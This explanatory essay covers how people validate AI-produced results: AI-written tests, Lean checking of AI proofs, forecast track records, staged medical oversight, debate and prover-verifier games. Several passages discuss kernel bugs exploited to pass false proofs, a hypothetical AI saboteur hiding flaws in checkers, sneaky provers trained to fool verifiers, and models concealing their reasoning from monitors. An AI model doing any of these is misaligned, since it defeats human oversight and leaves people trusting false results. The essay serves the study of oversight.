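In another experiment, models wrote tests for 164 programming problems, and Chen and colleagues ran the tests on programs known to be right or wrong. Tests by four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94–98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19–42% of the correct ones. The same models did much better when they judged programs directly. A closer look at one model's tests showed that 70% of the test sets ran properly but listed the wrong expected outputs.

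These tests tend to reject correct programs that don't match the model's mistaken expectations. A validator who counted only the wrong programs caught would miss this and think the tests were excellent. The original problem returns in a less visible form, because the tests look objective but still compare programs with expectations.

These results come mostly from older models that answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, the gap between judging and listing almost vanished on the simple word rules. Reasoning helped less with writing tests, where it narrowed the gap for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

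Chen and colleagues also improved the tests by discarding any set that rejected a program known to be correct. For the Qwen2.5 models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but only 20–39% of the test sets remained. Many of the discarded sets could be repaired by running the correct program and using its outputs as the expected answers. For one model, this raised the usable share from 21% to 69%, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of wrong programs.

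Both methods need a correct program to start from, but that may be what the validator is trying to find. A single example worked out by hand can also expose a bad test, but it covers far fewer cases, and an unusual solution may differ from the expected ones in the cases the example leaves out.

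## What machine checking settled in the AI mathematics of 2026

Language models often make mistakes when they write tests. Mathematicians had less of this problem in 2026 because people had agreed on how to state the most famous questions decades before AI systems answered them. Mathematicians then had to decide whether to accept answers that experts hadn't expected or hadn't been able to reach. This is the best natural experiment so far on validating unforeseen results, although nobody randomly assigned the results to different kinds of checks.

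### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first defines "even" and states the theorem in Lean's language, then writes a proof, for instance that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean turns this into a formal object with every step spelled out, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules.

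A validator has to trust the kernel but not the person or AI system that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow, even if the author was careless or dishonest. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a paper on software verification, therefore describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that contains no AI.

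Lean's kernel can't check that a statement means what its author intended. If someone defines "even" as "divisible by 4", Lean will accept a proof that the sum of two such numbers is also divisible by 4, and the theorem may still be labeled as one about even numbers. A person has to read the statement and its definitions.

Writing formal proofs used to take far more work than reading ordinary ones. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People and AI systems can now build on mathlib, a shared Lean library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

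### Four routes to acceptance

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so this disproof, unlike the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, needed an argument that someone had to follow. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified it. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model to formalise the whole disproof in Lean.

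Expert readers can judge several things at once, including whether the argument is right, whether it answers Erdős's question and whether its ideas are useful elsewhere. But expert reading doesn't scale well. With nine readers each, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need 6,498 readings.

In September, machine checking came first for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to these equations always stay well behaved. OpenAI showed that they don't, because part of an idealised fluid can start to flow infinitely fast. According to Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in 17 more. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta that ten years earlier nobody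 had believed this was possible. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had since developed the strategy that the AI proof built on, so by 2026 the answer was less of a surprise.

Machine checking also affected what people were willing to announce. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, whose team was working on related problems with AI, held back one result because its Lean verification hadn't finished. According to the post, mathematicians now use Lean to establish a claim to a theorem before writing a readable version.

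OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts on 6 October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?") reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts that had no Lean code a day later.

All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean code, but that alone is weak evidence for Lean. If withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three would still fall among the manuscripts without Lean code about 17% of the time, or 55% of the time if the same mistake caused all three. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. Three withdrawals in a day also don't give an error rate for the remaining manuscripts, because few people could have read many of them by then.

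AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis but hadn't foreseen the proof. Comparing the output with expectations can't show whether such a proof is correct, because every failed proof of the hypothesis also reached the expected conclusion.

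### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

In November, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out what someone should ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-written proof:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The post illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any attempted proof.

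A false misstatement is therefore usually noticed, because nobody can prove it. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. The post found that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who saw only that a paper came with verified code could easily assume that it did.

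Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that matter. The Xena Project's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that makes the list of groups wrong, since such a mistake would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence against a definition of "simple group" that is too narrow, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

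The second question can require powerful hardware to answer, though it sounds trivial. Before announcing its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the code. The author's own machine ran out of memory, so the author had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

The third question is what the proof assumes. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also add new axioms. According to Lean's documentation, a tool called Comparator automatically checks that the statement matches a reference version and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. Some assumptions are legitimate, but someone still has to read them. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, which takes some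 results from earlier papers as hypotheses. The human author checked the main definitions and statements.

The Xena Project says that nobody has yet applied all four questions to many of the OpenAI papers, though its author has no reason to expect failures. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a much smaller trial, suggests where problems are likely to appear. It applied the questions to 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, but after repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. However, 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved and had to be corrected, and the site listed another 20 problems to fix later.

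### The kernel bugs of July

Lean's reliability depends on its logic and on the program that implements it. On the logic, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that shows how to translate set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a type theory like Lean's. One can also translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make the connection more precise by showing that Lean can prove a statement in second-order arithmetic, a language about whole numbers and sets of them, if and only if the extended set theory can. A mathematician who accepts the extra axioms therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic.

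The checking program is a bigger worry. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make Lean accept a false theorem, but Lean (2026) said that the bug didn't affect checks made with Comparator.

Three days after Lean fixed that bug, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof was wrong, but both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent one, accepted it.

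*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how this happened. Lean lets users define new types of object, and a definition can include parameters. In certain nested definitions, a parameter that nothing else used dropped out before the kernel checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in that parameter and prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

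An ordinary proof couldn't trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks the parameter first, so the author had to use special code to send the definition straight to the kernel. But according to Lean's release notes, the exploit worked even with Comparator. It also affected lean4lean, another checker, in which this part was copied from the official kernel. Nanoda didn't have this bug. It accepted the file because the Collatz test used an old version with an unrelated bug, which Nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier.

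Fooling both kernels required two different bugs, so the second kernel made an attack harder. But their errors aren't independent in the usual sense if a system is searching for a file that passes both. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of really disproving the Collatz conjecture and a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to fool the main kernel. If that kernel accepts a disproof, the disproof has only about a 9% chance of being real. If 1 in 200 ways of fooling the main kernel would also fool a second one, acceptance by both raises that chance to about 95%.

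There is more reason to trust the Navier–Stokes proof than the Collatz file. The proof follows a strategy that human experts had developed, and OpenAI published a long written argument alongside it. A proof that depended on a kernel bug would be unlikely to have either.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticised Lean for putting too much into its kernel. He also said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura partly answered this in his post two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that nanoda has ever stopped a false theorem that people were about to believe.

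By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a formal proof that one of them, con-leche, is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so there is also a version in a different programming language. Users can run all the kernels with one command, though de Moura says the present method won't work for the billion-line libraries that people now propose.

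According to Huxiu, Hales raises the harder problem of how to show that AI systems that look for bugs in the kernel and help fix them haven't left a hidden flaw behind. The consistency proof for con-leche helps, but the official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. A saboteur would still have to make several kernels written by different people fail on the same file, which seems difficult but not impossible. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator.

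### Whether Lean confirmed the written proof

A reader may want to know whether a theorem is true, whether it is the theorem people were asking about, or why it is true. Most disputes about machine-checked proofs are over how much a Lean certificate helps answer each question.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct but deny that it confirms the written proof. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that incorrectly factored this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

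This results naturally from how AI systems produce formal proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This process doesn't reward the system for keeping the written proof's reasoning, and if that reasoning contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof should go through normal peer review, but they don't say it is wrong.

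They are right about this, and it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate in a different problem, because Lean hasn't verified it. The mathematician could use the weaker version that Lean has verified, if it is enough. The Navier–Stokes theorem is unaffected, since the Lean proof evidently doesn't need the stronger estimate.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities in the text. They show that resolving them can be harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result applies to methods meant to work for every text, so people can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code. The researchers did this with some help from ChatGPT, but found the work slow and delicate.

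*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to make such comparisons easier by splitting a written proof into parts and formalising them separately. Each step in the text then has a counterpart in the code, which makes the formal proof more useful for teaching and for checking whether the original argument works.

### The old case against formal verification

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarises, they objected to formal verification of programs because the proofs are so long, mechanical and unreadable that they never go through this process.

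The same paper develops the objection that a machine cannot, on its own, check that a formal statement correctly expresses an informal question. The machine can only compare formal objects, so someone first has to write the question formally, and that new formal statement needs checking too. The regress ends only when a person judges that some formal text means what they had in mind.

This shows that machine checking can't remove human judgement, but not how much judgement remains. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) replies that the reader now has to follow only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two, while Anthropic's proof takes 13 million lines. The classification of finite simple groups has 5,600 lines of definitions, which is a burden, but several people could share it.

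People can also test a formal statement before relying on it. Anyone who tried a few small numbers in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would soon have reached a = b = c = 0. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends testing software specifications in the same way, with many automatically generated inputs. Such tests catch many mistakes, but someone still has to decide the right answer in each case.

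The objection about use has held up less well. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) says that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. Other proofs constantly cite the theorems in mathlib, and more than 700 people have contributed to it. The objection better fits the thirteen million lines that an AI system wrote in 11 days, because people may rely on the final theorem but few will ever read, simplify or teach most of the code.

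### Correct proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the AI result on the Riemann hypothesis a proof, even if no one finds a mistake in it. They think people should be able to share and understand a proof, and gain insight from it. They add that proofs let people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle each reader can check the argument alone. The mathematician William Thurston held a similar view in the 1990s, when he wrote that mathematicians' real product is human understanding.

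De Toffoli and Duede also describe the usual explanation of why ordinary proofs work, which is that they could in principle be turned into complete formal proofs. If that explanation is right, a correct formal proof justifies a theorem at least as well as an ordinary one, and understanding is valuable for reasons other than justification. Reserving the word "proof" for arguments that people understand wouldn't reopen the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

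Understanding a proof matters more when someone wants to do something new with the result, because a reader who knows why the argument works can see which assumptions it needs and whether the method might solve another problem. By late August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster had called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two planned to spend longer on a better version.

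Understanding can also come later, as it did with the Jacobian counterexample. A correct formal proof at least lets people study an argument without the risk of spending months on it and then finding it is wrong. But nobody has to do the work of understanding these proofs, and there is a lot of it. Huxiu reports that Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining results and opening new directions, and less for being the first to solve a problem.

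Benjamin Friedman makes a different complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians should hold themselves to a standard by which he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He describes Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic who challenges each step of an argument, and finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

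Friedman is right that someone who trusts a certificate isn't in the same position as someone who has followed the proof. But mathematicians already often rely on other people's word. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. With Lean, by contrast, anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, and they can use a kernel that somebody else wrote. They still have to trust the software, but they don't have to rely on the author's reputation, which is useful when the author is an AI system.

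### What made acceptance possible

These results were easier to accept than most surprising claims for four reasons. People had stated the questions precisely before the answers existed. The justification for an answer could be written down in full, so nobody had to run an experiment. The program that checked the proof was separate from the system that wrote it. The statement was much shorter than the proof, so people could check the statement themselves.

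Theorems in theoretical computer science have the same advantages. So does some software, such as a sorting routine or a compiler, when someone has written an exact specification. A formal proof can then show that the program meets its specification, but not that the computer running it will behave as expected. The philosopher James Fetzer raised this objection to program verification in the 1980s.

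Physics shares these advantages only for its calculations. The Navier–Stokes result is about a fluid that can be divided into ever smaller parts, while real fluids consist of molecules, so the proof has no immediate practical consequences. A machine can check what follows from a set of equations, but we need measurements to find out whether the equations describe a real fluid.

In medicine and most of biology, the important claims are about what happens in the world, and a proof can't settle them. An AI system might prove that a drug works in a mathematical model of a disease, and Lean could confirm every step. Doctors would still need a trial, because patients may differ from the model.

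## Trusting the process that produced an answer

A validator who can't check an AI system's answer directly can judge it by the process that produced it. Doctors judge drugs in a similar way. They rarely repeat the trial behind a drug they prescribe. They trust the drug because a regulator examined the evidence, and because most drugs that pass this process work about as well as expected.

### Outputs and processes

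The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines an answer, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader could learn string theory and check the book, or look into the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

Most judgements mix the two. Carlsmith's example is a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi. Suppose truthful suspects give an alibi this good half the time and ordinary liars 5% of the time. The alibi then multiplies the odds that the suspect is truthful by 10. But if the suspect is a brilliant liar who could invent one this good half the time, the same alibi is no evidence of truthfulness. A validator who finds an AI system's argument convincing is in a similar position, because the argument's value as evidence depends on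 how well the system could argue for something false.

Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of AI as a question of how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. An experimenter could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones with known answers, and use the results to estimate how it will do on problems nobody can check. This works only if the model isn't deliberately behaving better on the problems people can check.

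The idea resembles reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In the theory's simplest form, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if they don't know how eyesight works. By the same reasoning, a validator could be justified in accepting an answer from a reliable system that nobody understands.

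In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to the idea that reliability alone justifies a belief, using the example of a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists. When the clairvoyant suddenly feels sure that the US president is in New York, believing this seems irrational, even though the feeling is reliable. Whatever this implies about justification in general, a validator needs evidence that a system is reliable, even if the system is in fact reliable.

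Track records are also hard to interpret because the process that produced an answer can be described in several ways. When a model makes a claim about a new protein, the process could be described as that model answering questions, answering biology questions, or answering questions unlike any in its tests. All three descriptions are correct, but their error rates may be very different, and it is unclear which one the evidence should be about. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

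### When it matters that nobody understands the system

People can inspect every number in a neural network and still not understand how it reaches its outputs. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that this opacity is harmless when scientists use a network to find ideas and then justify the results independently.

In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then found the three geometric quantities that mattered most to the predictions and used them to write a conjecture. The first version had counterexamples, so they revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so nobody has to trust the network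 to accept the theorem.

In another case, a neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would happen much better than the existing theory did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in those predictions, although geophysicists hadn't thought them relevant. According to Duede, the improved theory then needed its own evidence.

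Opacity matters when the output is itself the finding, such as a medical diagnosis that a doctor will act on. The main evidence for the finding is then the model's past accuracy, which Duede thinks usually falls short of what scientific fields require.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply a similar standard to mathematics. They imagine a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. In their view, a strong enough record would give other people good reason to believe the genius's next claim, but it would not give them mathematical knowledge. The 1977 computer proof of the four colour theorem did provide such knowledge, because the mathematicians behind it understood how the program checked each of 1,834 cases. A neural network that had never made a mistake in testing could approve the same cases without proving anything. Attaching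 a transparent proof checker to the network would solve the problem.

This standard is reasonable for a theorem, which other mathematicians will build on, but it is too strict for many practical decisions. Someone deciding whether to leave town before a storm needs a forecast that is probably right, and can't wait for a proof.

A validator can try to examine the process more directly by reading the reasoning that many language models write before answering, but this evidence is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

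### The record of hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a good test of how far a track record can justify trust. Anyone can check a five-day forecast, but only after the five days have passed.

During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, giving the storm's expected position and strength at eight times over the next five days. After the season, it compares these with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that it also measures skill, defined as

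skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for a storm's path is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but no information about the current atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 300 nautical miles and the forecast by 90, the forecast's error is 70% smaller, so its skill is 70%. Measuring skill keeps a forecaster from looking good just because a season's storms were easy to predict.

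The Center began using AI models in June 2025. In the Atlantic that year, Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official forecasts of storm paths up to three days ahead. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, found that DeepMind's was the best individual model by a considerable margin for Hurricane Melissa, whose path was very hard to predict.

DeepMind's model did even better against the official forecasts in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in the Atlantic and Pacific through 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storm paths were up to 30% better than the official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones.

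In October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). A forecaster who judged the model by its agreement with the others would have discounted its forecast.

The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros that relying on the model makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right. Meteorologists had thought that accurate forecasts of storm strength required very detailed data. But Google DeepMind, which developed the model, says in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it makes them using a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, and that researchers still don't know why this works.

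Forecasters came to rely on the model anyway because its record was unusually informative. Each forecast had a clear result within days, and other models had predicted the same storms, so it was easy to see which did best. Forecasters could also watch how the model performed before giving it much influence. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the Center added the model to some of its blended forecasts only in 2026, the year after it began using AI.

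However, the 240 Atlantic forecasts the Center issued in 2025 provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because the season had only 13 named storms and successive forecasts of one storm are likely to share mistakes. The results are more convincing because they held up over two seasons and in two oceans.

Human forecasters still decide what to tell the public, partly because the models' forecasts can change sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's predicted path jumped back and forth, while the official one moved steadily east. DeepMind's errors were smaller overall. But predictable forecasts are valuable in their own right, because people can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent.

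### Cases outside the record

A good record on one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee a good record on another, even for the same storms. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts beat the centre's conventional model on storm paths in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI model had essentially no skill at forecasting storm strength. This was largely because it was trained on coarse data in which hurricanes look weaker than they are. DeepMind avoided this problem by also training on historical measurements of storm strength.

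Very rare events are a harder test. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every Category 3 to 5 storm from a model's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model couldn't forecast them accurately. But they also found signs that a model could learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another, so an event can be new to one region and still be covered by records from elsewhere.

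Later work on record-breaking weather was more encouraging. Earlier tests had found that AI models underestimated new records, especially those that broke the old record by a wide margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that this can happen even to a perfect forecaster. Suppose that each day's temperature is equally likely to be 35°C or 41°C, and a model forecasts the average, 38°C. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 41°C will find that the forecast was three degrees too low every time.

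Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI systems that give a range of possible outcomes, and counted false alarms as well as missed records. They beat a leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. As records fell by wider margins, the AI systems' advantage shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme heat records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI did better on record heat, and weather station measurements confirmed this.

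The scoring method can change which system looks better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compared AI models with a physics-based model that predicts record-breaking weather much more often than they do. The physics-based model usually scores better if the test includes only extremes that happened, while the AI models usually score better if false alarms count for more than misses. A validator therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before using a track record to judge which system to trust.

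DeepMind's model has a mixed record on cyclones by these stricter standards. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual location than the physics-based system did. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and its ranges of possible outcomes were not well calibrated.

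A model's reliability can extend beyond the cases in its track record, but someone has to test whether it does. Weather models can be tested often because record-breaking weather keeps occurring, but a system that proposes a new theory of a disease may not face a comparable case for years.

The Isaias forecast was surprising, but it was about a Category 2 hurricane, and the model's record included other hurricanes. That record is a good reason to take such a surprise seriously, but a record is a much weaker reason to believe an output that is surprising because it concerns something the record doesn't include, such as a mechanism nobody has studied. The same limit applies to Vingean uncertainty, since confidence that a stronger player will win also rests on past games.

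### Acceptance in stages

A validator can build a record while limiting the harm from mistakes. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens:

- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription
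- up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards
- after that, they check a weekly sample

If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that error rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time. Smaller error rates are even easier to miss:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
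| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, physicians would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. If the system then treated 100,000 people, even a 0.1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong prescriptions.

These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half of them, 100 approvals without a correction are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The figures also assume that later patients resemble the early ones. Suppose one patient in 200 has a different skin condition that looks like acne, and the system gets all of these patients wrong. There is a 61% chance that none of them is among the first 100.

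The weekly sample can reveal that a system has become worse, though not immediately. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three.

The pilot is sensible mainly because the possible harm is small. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so a review after treatment starts will usually still be in time. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

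Staged acceptance also needs many similar cases. If a system proposes only one new theory, there is no initial batch of 100 for an expert to approve, but a laboratory can still test the theory in a small, inexpensive experiment before running a large one.

### Debate between AI systems

When an answer is hard to judge and has no useful track record behind it, a validator can have AI systems debate it, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may know much less than they do. Each system's training rewards it only for winning.

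Suppose system A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £1 million and system B disagrees. A has to state the total for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to £1 million. If A's overall total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals is wrong too. B picks that half, A splits it again, and so on. After ten rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it. The judge has done ten additions instead of more than a thousand. If A's claim is true, A can give correct totals throughout, so B never has an error to point to.

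Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP and probably many more. But perfect play may require far more computation than any real system has.

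Experiments with imperfect debaters have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had people judge disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. They were up to 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing only one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied overseers much weaker than the systems they oversee. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw the stronger system had hidden in code.

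Debate therefore seems to help, but much less reliably than the theorem might suggest. It also can't expose a mistake that both debaters and the judge share, which is a risk because AI checkers often make the same errors. Carlsmith doubts that even a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory by breaking it into parts and listening to debates about each one.

### Training systems to be checkable

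Prover-verifier games train one system to write answers that a weaker one can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024):

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did.
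3. They trained the verifier again on the new solutions and repeated the process.

The verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But training the helpful prover to be easy to check made it somewhat less capable, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

An ideal verifier would accept a good argument for every right answer and reject every argument for a wrong one. Training pushes the verifier toward this ideal but doesn't guarantee it, since a stronger prover might find tricks that the sneaky prover never tried. Like the assessors that forecast a model's success, the verifier learns from problems with known answers, so it may not work on open questions.

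### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a deeper problem with debate. A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is, and the honest debater may not be able to find it either.

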